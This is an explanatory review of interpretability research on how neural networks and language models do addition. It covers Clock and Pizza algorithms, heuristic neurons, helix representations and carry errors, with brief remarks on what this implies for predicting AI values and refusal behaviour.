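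According to the exact theorem, remainders can identify a number. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. Each set of numbers that share a remainder is called a coset. The method works for 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor. A prime modulus such as 13 can't be split up this way.

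An approximate coset is a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. For 9 + 7 with modulus 13, the right answer is 3. The numbers around it at frequency 1 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and at frequency 5 they are 0, 8, 3, 11 and 6. Only 3 is in both sets. The invented bag of 500 heuristics for ordinary addition worked similarly, since "ends in 5" is an exact coset and a range of nine consecutive numbers is an approximate one.

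McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies such a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random, and we want the right answer to beat every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ. This is guaranteed if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a lead of a tenth and a probability of one half, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and twelve for a modulus of one million. This number grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, as does the number of conditions in the exact theorem.

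They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, with fixed and ordinary attention, and with prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted, except in a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. Adding either a layer or trainable embeddings greatly reduced the number, and the researchers don't know why. Nearly all neurons in the first layer followed a simple wave in each input, although later layers of transformers also contained more complicated neurons. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, the networks chose the corresponding frequencies more often than others.

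### How different are the Clock and the Pizza?

Zhong and colleagues described the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues count them as two implementations of one algorithm. The disagreement is partly about levels of analysis, in Marr's sense. McCracken and colleagues place the description that the Clock and the Pizza share at Marr's computational level, though they also call it an algorithm.

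A follow-up by much the same team also disputes the difference at a lower level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 networks trained on addition modulo 59. In the first layer after attention, networks of the supposed Clock type represented the midpoint of the inputs in almost exactly the same way as those of the Pizza type. The same was true of the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The team concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side was clearly different, as it kept the two positions separate and responded about equally strongly to all pairs.

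This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin the computation alike, but they can still process the same midpoint differently afterward. Zhong and colleagues found that the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs in one kind of network and much less in the other.

The claim of a single algorithm is also easier to satisfy than it may seem. The definition of an approximate coset includes any set of neighbors on the circle, so any neuron whose input follows a wave is active only on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of this is short because the result follows mostly from the definition. The hard part was showing that neurons in so many networks follow such waves.

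The best description for forecasting depends on the question. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is enough to predict that a network with several well-chosen frequencies will add every pair correctly. But to predict whether 9 + 3 has less support than 6 + 6, we need the factor from the Pizza algorithm, and then the second frequencies that Yip and colleagues found.

### Why the held-out pairs are a weak test

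The network's success on held-out pairs shows that it has done more than memorize, but those pairs are still in distribution. With modulus 113 and 30% of the pairs used for training, each number appears in about 34 training pairs as the first input and about 34 as the second, so only the combination is new in a held-out pair.

Some test pairs are barely new because they only reverse a training pair, such as 7 + 9 when 9 + 7 is in the training data. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) found that for modulus 61, with a third of all pairs used for training, about a third of the test pairs were reversed training pairs. When the network in He and colleagues' experiment had only memorized the training data, it already answered such pairs correctly but failed on the other test pairs. The network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, so it can't distinguish 7 + 9 from 9 + 7.

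Larger inputs can't provide a stronger test either, because a network trained with modulus 113 has embeddings only for 0 to 112. If an engineer added one for 113, its values would be arbitrary, and the output would depend on them. As with the 8-digit adder, the recipe could produce a larger network but doesn't extend this one.

### Adding with variables

Changing how the numbers reach the network can make the test harder. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", where the correct answer modulo 59 is 36. They held out about 30% of the number pairs in every form. If 1 + 3 was held out, so was c + 3 whenever c stood for 1. They also kept some variables out of the first or the last place in the sum, so the network might see 14 + b but never b + 14.

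The trained network got 99.4% of the held-out pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new places. Attention looks up the number assigned to each variable, using a variant of the induction head, and passes it to the second-layer MLP, which adds the numbers using the usual Fourier features. When the researchers skipped the lookup and fed pairs of numbers directly into the MLP, the MLP got 99.94% of all pairs right. The state just before the MLP was also nearly the same for "3 + 4" as for two variables standing for 3 and 4, so the network uses one general addition mechanism for both kinds of question.

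The two mechanisms developed at different times. The network could add plain numbers after about 5,000 training steps, but at step 14,500 it still failed completely on sums with the variable b in one of the two positions. Attention wasn't retrieving b's number properly, so the MLP received the wrong input. The problem had disappeared by step 16,000. A second training run showed the same kind of delay with a different variable. Someone who had examined only the addition mechanism at step 10,000 would have found it sound and missed these failures.

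To learn to add unseen pairs of plain numbers, the network also needed training data that contained at least about a quarter of all pairs. Exoo and colleagues studied one small network design and examined one training run in detail, so the thresholds may not apply to larger models.

### The implication for forecasting values

If researchers understood how a model weighs honesty against kindness as well as they understand these networks, they could predict its choice in every combination of a fixed list of situations, including combinations nobody had tested. They could also find the combinations where the model only narrowly favors honesty, even if it had been honest in every test so far. But they would need to understand the whole mechanism, because the main frequencies of the Pizza algorithm suggest weak spots that other parts of the network largely compensate for, and a sound addition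 mechanism gives wrong answers when attention passes it the wrong number.

They would also need to know which situations the mechanism covers. The definition of modular addition specifies every possible input, but nobody has a complete list of situations that call for honesty. A new situation may not correspond to anything the mechanism represents. Knowing the procedure would then be of little help in predicting behavior, just as knowing the Clock for modulus 113 is of little help in predicting what the network would do with an input of 113.

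## Arithmetic in language models: the evidence for a bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict all kinds of text, so they may not learn it in the same way as the networks trained only on modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models run a general procedure or recall stored answers. They concluded that the models instead rely on a bag of heuristics.

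The study examined four open models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Newer models have since surpassed all four, and two were poor at arithmetic even at the time of the study. With numbers up to 300, Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while Pythia-6.9B got 30% and 4%. The most detailed results are for Llama-3-8B.

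### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

Each prompt had two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, such as "226 − 68 =". Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, 100 per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to check it. They paired each prompt with one that had a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched one attention head or MLP at a time. The more probability a patch moved from 158 to 38, the more important they considered that head or MLP.

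The circuit matched the account Stolfo and colleagues had proposed, in which attention moves the numbers to the last position and later MLPs produce the answer. The first MLP also adds information about each number at that number's own position. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. Probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on.

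To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many arithmetic prompts. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, and compared this ratio with the ratio for the full model and the ratio when they averaged everything:

faithfulness = (ratio for circuit − ratio with everything averaged) / (ratio for full model − ratio with everything averaged)

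The result averaged 0.96 across the four operations. The ratio falls below 1 only when another token has a higher logit than the right answer, so the circuit can score 0.96 on a prompt it answers incorrectly. The average therefore doesn't mean that the circuit alone answers 96% of prompts correctly.

The researchers then patched individual neurons in the later MLPs. For each operation, keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers (3,200 neurons, about 1.5% of the total) was enough for high faithfulness. The sets for different operations overlapped only partly, so the researchers analyzed each operation separately.

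### How weak rules can single out 158

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues recorded how active it was for every pair of numbers up to 300 and checked which answers its output supported. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. They identified five types of heuristic from many such patterns.

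| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or result within an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or result with a given remainder | Subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Particular digits in particular places | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
| Identical numbers | Two equal numbers | Subtractions such as 45 − 45 |
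| Several results | A few unrelated answers, in division only | Divisions with results 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Neurons that respond to the result usually support matching answers directly, while those that respond to only one of the two numbers often provide information for later layers instead.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possible answers to 226 − 68. We can add two invented rules to see how the model could narrow this down. One supports every number that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10, and the other supports every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each of the three rules adds one point, some of the totals are:

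| Answer | 150 to 180 | Remainder 8 (divided by 10) | Remainder 2 (divided by 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No other number up to 999 gets three points. The two remainder rules are only an illustration. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in the first MLP that responds to single numbers ending in 8, but they would classify a rule for answers ending in 8 as a digit pattern. The model may have no rule for remainders after division by 3.

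An automated procedure assigned the neurons to these types. For a heuristic that covered 500 prompts, for example, it took the 500 prompts for which a neuron was most active and gave the neuron that label if the heuristic covered at least 60% of them. For neurons that support answers directly, the choice of prompts also depended on how much the neuron supported the right answer. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the important neurons received at least one.

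### Removing the heuristics

If these labels are right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect the prompts it covers. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic covered and 100 control prompts that it didn't. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the covered prompts. It fell there by an average of 29 points from 95%, so the model still answered most of them correctly. Other heuristics also supported the right answers, and some neurons stayed inactive on prompts that their label covered.

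The researchers therefore also removed neurons from many heuristics at once. For 226 − 68, for example, they would identify the heuristics that apply to 226, 68 and the answer, 158, and remove the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. Those other neurons were also important for arithmetic in general, so the difference can't come only from damaging arithmetic neurons.

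But the comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers chose the targeted neurons for their close fit to a label and the control neurons at random. Neurons whose heuristics don't apply are also likely to be fairly inactive on the prompt, so zeroing them changes little. The two experiments are still good evidence that the model combines many partial contributions and that the labels help predict which neurons matter for a given prompt. A stronger test would replace the neurons with the rules that supposedly describe them and check whether the model still gets the right answers. Nanda and colleagues did this for most neurons in their modular addition network.

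### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues found no evidence that Llama-3-8B gets arithmetic prompts wrong because too few heuristics apply to them. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong.

They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the right answer's logit. This total was slightly lower when the model was wrong, apparently because some neurons responded too weakly to prompts they should cover, or raised the logit too little when they did respond.

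This can happen with the invented rules for 158 if the range neuron responds weakly to 226 − 68 and adds only 0.2 points instead of 1. The right answer then has 2.2 points, while 188 still has 2. All three rules still apply, but the lead has fallen from 1 point to 0.2, so a small contribution from another neuron could make the model answer 188.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The difference in support and the sample were both small. The measurement also covered only the right answer, but whether the model makes a mistake depends as well on how much support the best wrong answer gets.

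### Heuristics during training

In modular addition, the general procedure replaces memorized answers during training. To see whether the heuristics had likewise replaced an earlier mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues examined publicly released saved versions of Pythia-6.9B. They checked the model every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest version that met their standard for good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

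The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to a prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

There was no sign of a sudden change from one mechanism to another in this period. But the model could have memorized answers before step 23,000, when it was worse at arithmetic. The tests used only prompts that Pythia answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about the many additions and subtractions it got wrong.

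### Do the categories fit?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the model may divide up the task differently. For example, the ten answers that one addition neuron supports most strongly are the numbers from 250 to 259, but its labels are "results from 240 to 270", "results from 250 to 300" and "5 in the tens place". Each label is roughly right, but none is exact. The figure of 91% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there were so many overlapping ranges and patterns to choose from.

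In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check. They gave the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on a chosen property of the sum. For each last digit, they found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from the rest almost perfectly. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but these were less precise and may respond to the approximate size of the sum.

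Arora and colleagues found less evidence for rules based on remainders. Apart from the last digit, they found one neuron that distinguished odd from even sums and one that responded to divisibility by 5. Every neuron was close to chance at distinguishing remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. Nikankin and colleagues' categories include these remainders, but they also cover operations other than addition and the numbers in the question. For example, one of their multiplication neurons responds to multiples of 13. Still, some of the remainder labels for addition may be accidental matches.

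*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) starts with explanations of the behavior instead of patterns in the neurons. It defines several possible heuristics and the correct rule before examining how models compare quantities. It then measures how well each explanation predicts the models' answers and the effects of interventions. Nikankin and colleagues didn't compare their bag of heuristics with a particular algorithm in this way.

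### A bag, or parts of a procedure?

The ablation results are also compatible with an algorithm. In the modular addition networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons follow a short recipe and together form an algorithm, but removing the neurons most active for a particular sum would presumably do similar damage.

Showing that a language model has only a bag of heuristics would require showing that no such recipe exists. Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics "unrelated", but their experiments don't establish this. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that the heuristic neurons may be parts of a procedure that handles each digit separately. They base this on a small exploratory analysis in which many neurons strongly connected to one digit position also showed patterns like those of the heuristics. Work on Fourier features and on addition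 neurons shared between tasks also points to more organization than a list of separate rules would have.

The way Llama splits text into tokens may also have influenced the result. Llama-3-8B produces 158 as a single token, so it can't write one digit before working out the next, as a person does in column addition. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers digit by digit might use a different mechanism.

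The questions also used only numbers up to 300, most of which are probably common in the training data. The researchers describe the errors as a failure to generalize, even though the errors they studied occurred within this range. The study didn't test much larger numbers, where a bag of heuristics may well fail.

The heuristics seem to work when the same calculation appears in a different format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, especially the top 50 to 100 in each layer.

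Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from how the model activates it. The result fits this conclusion, but these neurons help produce the answer at the last position, so copying their activations may mostly copy the answer. The mistake could have happened earlier, for example when the model interpreted the word problem.

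### Are neurons the right unit?

The evidence for heuristics also depends on whether it makes sense to describe a network neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) argued that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activations down into simpler features.

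By late 2026, several groups had challenged this view. Arora and colleagues pointed out that earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. When they used the activations before this mixing and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to explain almost completely how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

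In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested related claims on one large model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's specialized neurons increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single main role.

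*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extended the measurement to 23 open models. Within the same 2.9% limit, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 286,000 for each token, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. Individual neurons may be easy to understand even when a complete account of the model's behavior is far too long to read.

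*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B supports "John" for two topics with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, but these neurons generally represent related concepts.

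Arithmetic neurons can have equally misleading descriptions. Arora and colleagues found one that is closely associated with sums ending in 7. Its automated description, based on the text that activates it, is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in discussions of US presidents. Someone searching for arithmetic neurons by their descriptions could easily have missed it.

This work makes it more reasonable to analyze arithmetic neuron by neuron, as Nikankin and colleagues did. But it doesn't settle whether the neurons form a bag of heuristics or an algorithm, because the neurons in a modular addition network are also easy to describe.

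### If safety behavior worked this way

There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300. At 97% accuracy, Llama-3-8B would get about 2,700 of them wrong. A test on 100 random sums would find about three of these mistakes and reveal little about where the others are.

If a model refused harmful requests using a similar bag of heuristics, it might refuse 97% of them and still comply with some that look no more unusual than the rest. The average refusal rate wouldn't show which ones. Checking that several heuristics apply to a request wouldn't be enough to rule out a failure, because in arithmetic plenty of heuristics applied even when the model answered incorrectly. To find the failures by examining the model's internals, researchers would have to compare the total support for refusing with the total support for complying on each request.

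## Arithmetic in language models: the evidence for a shared addition procedure

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and found many small rules. Other researchers started from how language models represent numbers and found regularities that connect many of those neurons.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first gave GPT-J the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and examined how its internal state after the first layer varied with the number. Parts of the state repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part increased roughly linearly for numbers up to 99.

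The repeating parts are Fourier features, like the circles in modular addition networks, but their periods fit the decimal system. On the circle with period 10, all numbers ending in 6 share a position. On the circle with period 2, even numbers are at one point and odd numbers are opposite them. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a circle with period 100 and combined the four circles with the straight line:

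state for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here C is a table of fitted weights. With a single circle, the formula describes a helix, because the position goes around the circle while also moving along the line. To add 36 and 59, a model can add their positions on each circle:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
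| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on sums with the wrong first number and patched in the state for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.3. Patching in only the helix's approximation of that state raised it by 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

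In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't find the step that multiplies the cosines and sines. The Pizza procedure also ends with the sum's position on a circle, so their evidence is stronger for how the model represents the sum than for how it computes it. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that using the helix may be one method among several.

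### When the circles are usable

Regular patterns in a model's embeddings don't show that the model can use them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every pretrained language model they examined. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

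They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 even though its peak at period 10 was larger. A peak means only that numbers with different last digits differ on average. If numbers with the same last digit also differ a lot, the groups can overlap too much for a probe to separate them.

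Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared. The peaks remained, but the transformer's score fell to chance. The transformer needed to learn which words and other numbers each number appears with to form usable groups. Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance throughout, which is consistent with Arora and colleagues finding no neurons for these remainders in Llama-3.1-8B.

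Training only on addition can also produce usable circles, depending on how the numbers are split into tokens. When numbers of up to nine digits are split into groups of three, the network must compute each group modulo 1,000. Networks trained this way consistently learned periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number was a single token, the result depended on the random seed, and some runs never generalized. In base 15, the networks learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. Training on addition therefore doesn't guarantee particular periods, which come from the number system and the tokens.

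### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes parallel paths for mental arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum roughly and the other computes its last digit. The slow and fast circles of the helix have similar roles.

The researchers traced the paths with attribution graphs, which show how much each internal feature contributes to other features and to the answer. Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer model before applying it to Haiku.

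The feature for 6 + 9 also helps Haiku predict text that contains no written sum. For example, it is active when Haiku completes the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku also uses its features for 4 + 5 when it calculates (4 + 5) × 3. These features support the answer 9 by default, but other features that respond to the unfinished calculation help the model use 9 as an intermediate result. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help with either task.

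### Adding months, weekdays and hours

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for several kinds of question. The model represents months on a circle with 12 places, so it could find the month six months after August by moving six places around the circle. Alternatively, it could add 6 to 8, August's number, and convert 14 into February.

To find out which it does, the researchers used distributed alignment search. They first wrote down a simple causal model, with variables for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. They then looked for a few directions in the network's state that carry one of these variables, and copied only the components along those directions from one run to another:

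new state = old state + R(Rᵀ × other state − Rᵀ × old state)

The matrix R contains the directions, eight of them for months. Multiplying a state by Rᵀ gives its components along these directions. Multiplying the difference between two states' components by R gives the change to make to the full state. The search adjusts R, but not the network, until the patched run gives the answer that the causal model predicts. If the directions in R encode the starting month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October.

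Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could replace the starting month or the number of months separately in over 95% of cases. Just after it, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the result now worked almost every time. Weekdays and hours showed the same pattern, so the model seems to combine the two inputs in this MLP.

The researchers then patched results between tasks. Copying the result from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. This worked in at least 40% of cases for each kind of question. For months, it worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, copying the result from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to produce 14. For months, this worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

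The search could find directions that make patches succeed but contribute little to the model's normal computation. But the researchers ran it separately for each task and never trained it on patches between tasks, so that possibility wouldn't easily explain why those patches worked. The model also distinguished totals that lead to the same month. Patching questions with totals of 9 and 21 into a plain sum produced different numbers, though both totals mean September and would share a point on a circle with 12 places.

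Llama was much better at adding than at converting the total. The researchers asked about additions of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months:

| Question | Up to one cycle added | Up to two cycles added | Total within the first cycle | Total beyond the first cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

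For "twenty months after October", the total is 30 (October is month 10) and the right answer is June. When the model got such questions wrong, the researchers patched its result into a plain sum, and the correct total came out in 63% of these interventions. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

### What the 28 neurons contribute

The 28 important neurons in layer 18 form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. By Feucht and colleagues' threshold, 16 of these neurons matter for months and 15 for weekdays. Each neuron adds a small arrow to its group's circle, and together the arrows point toward the position of the sum.

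We can see why several periods help by scoring each candidate answer as in modular addition, with all the circles counting equally.

| Distance from the right answer | Periods 2, 5, 10, 100 | All six periods | All except period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 3.12 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

With only four periods, an answer that is wrong by 10 scores almost as high as the right one. Adding periods 20 and 50 increases the right answer's lead. Without period 2, the strongest competitors are the numbers next to the right answer. When Feucht and colleagues silenced the two neurons with this period, probability did move from the right answer to its neighbors. The last row fits the answers that were 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, and the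 model needs other information to tell them apart.

The researchers also located the circles using only plain sums and then changed the positions on them during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved toward the new totals, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles about tenfold. Other parts of the model probably also influence the answer.

### Mistakes at a carry

Longer sums reveal a step that single-token answers hide. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes one digit per token and starts on the left, so it needs to know the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that it estimates a quantity they call the carry potential:

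carry potential = sum of the next column / 10 + sum of the column after that / 100 + …

The whole-number part of the carry potential is the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. For 123 + 392 + 184, the carry potential is 1.99, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 699. Replacing 184 with 185 raises the carry potential to 2.00, so the carry is 2 and the answer is 700. A small error in estimating the carry potential could change the first digit.

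Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Digits that were wrong by one clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The pattern fit random noise in the carry potential with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. Noise of that size would produce the wrong carry about 42% of the time at a carry potential of 1.99 and almost never at 1.51. The researchers also pushed the model's final state toward a higher or lower carry, and found that a smaller push changed the digit when the state was near the threshold.

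A probe could read the last digit of a column's sum with 98.6% accuracy and the correct output digit with 94.9% accuracy. But when the researchers replaced the model's output with the probe's reading of the correct output digit, they fixed only about 32% of the wrong digits, so the high overall accuracy doesn't mean that the correct digit was available nearly every time the model wrote a wrong one.

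They also tried reading the column sum and the carry potential separately, and changing the output only when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. A related test showed that the carry estimate was the weaker of the two. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised the share to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%.

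*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a cruder mechanism, in which a model estimates the carry from the next column alone, and reports that accuracy on sums of several numbers falls where this heuristic predicts. With two numbers, one column is enough unless it adds up to 9, which happens for 10% of random columns. With three numbers, column sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous, and these make up 20% of columns. The two accounts make different predictions when the next column adds up to 19. With a strict limit of one column, carry values of 1.92 and 1.99 would be equally difficult, whereas the noise in Wen and colleagues' account would cause errors about 5% of the time at 1.92 and 42% at 1.99.

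Larger models have made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked several models, since superseded, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model shifted one of the numbers a few places. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

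The carrying mistakes were largely independent. If a model gets each close case wrong with probability p, it answers a sum with n close cases correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 20 close cases, that is 82%. Independent mistakes look more like the result of an unreliable procedure than of a missing rule for carrying, which would cause the same mistake every time.

### Multiplication fails differently

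Wen and colleagues' explanation doesn't extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 products. For products of two-digit numbers, the carry potential predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors less well than a constant error rate would have. But when this model got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity (odd or even) in that place 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the two highest places, most wrong digits were off by one.

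The pattern suggests that the model represents a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than its exact value. A circle with period 2 could encode parity, but Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested, so it may be specific to Qwen models rather than a general feature of how language models multiply.

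### Many heuristics or one procedure?

A neuron that supports answers from 150 to 180 and one that supports answers ending in 8 look like two separate heuristics. They could also belong to two circles on which the model represents numbers, one with a long period and one with period 10. A number's position on a circle varies as a wave when the number increases. A wave with a long period has a broad peak, which looks like a range, while a wave with period 10 peaks at every number with the same last digit.

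Several results favor a shared addition procedure over a list of unrelated rules. The same neurons contribute to different tasks, they fall into a few groups with decimal periods, and each group's contributions add up to the sum's position on a circle. These circles also explain why totals can come out 100 too high and why neighboring answers gain support when the neurons with period 2 are silent. Unrelated rules would need a separate explanation for each result.

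The case for a bag of heuristics is that no short procedure yet reproduces what the neurons do. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves and kept about 75% of the performance they got with the real values, so irregular details that the waves leave out evidently matter too. Each neuron also needed its own 27 fitted numbers, or about 124,000 in all. That describes the neurons' behavior compactly, but it is far longer than a table of the 10,000 answers.

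To distinguish between the two readings, researchers could derive one formula for each period from sums of numbers below 50, replace the neurons with these formulas, and test the model on larger numbers it normally adds correctly. If the neurons carry out one procedure, most answers should stay right, and the mistakes should occur where the formulas score the right answer only slightly above the next best. If the neurons are separate rules, the formulas should fail on the larger numbers.

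For now, the two readings conflict less than they seem to. Single neurons in these models fit the definition of heuristics, but the newer evidence counts against Nikankin and colleagues' claim that the heuristics are unrelated. For small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, a shared, somewhat noisy addition procedure better describes what layer 18 does. This doesn't show that the whole model runs an algorithm, because nobody has explained how the later layers turn 14 into February, and their errors suggest that this step may rely on heuristics or stored answers.

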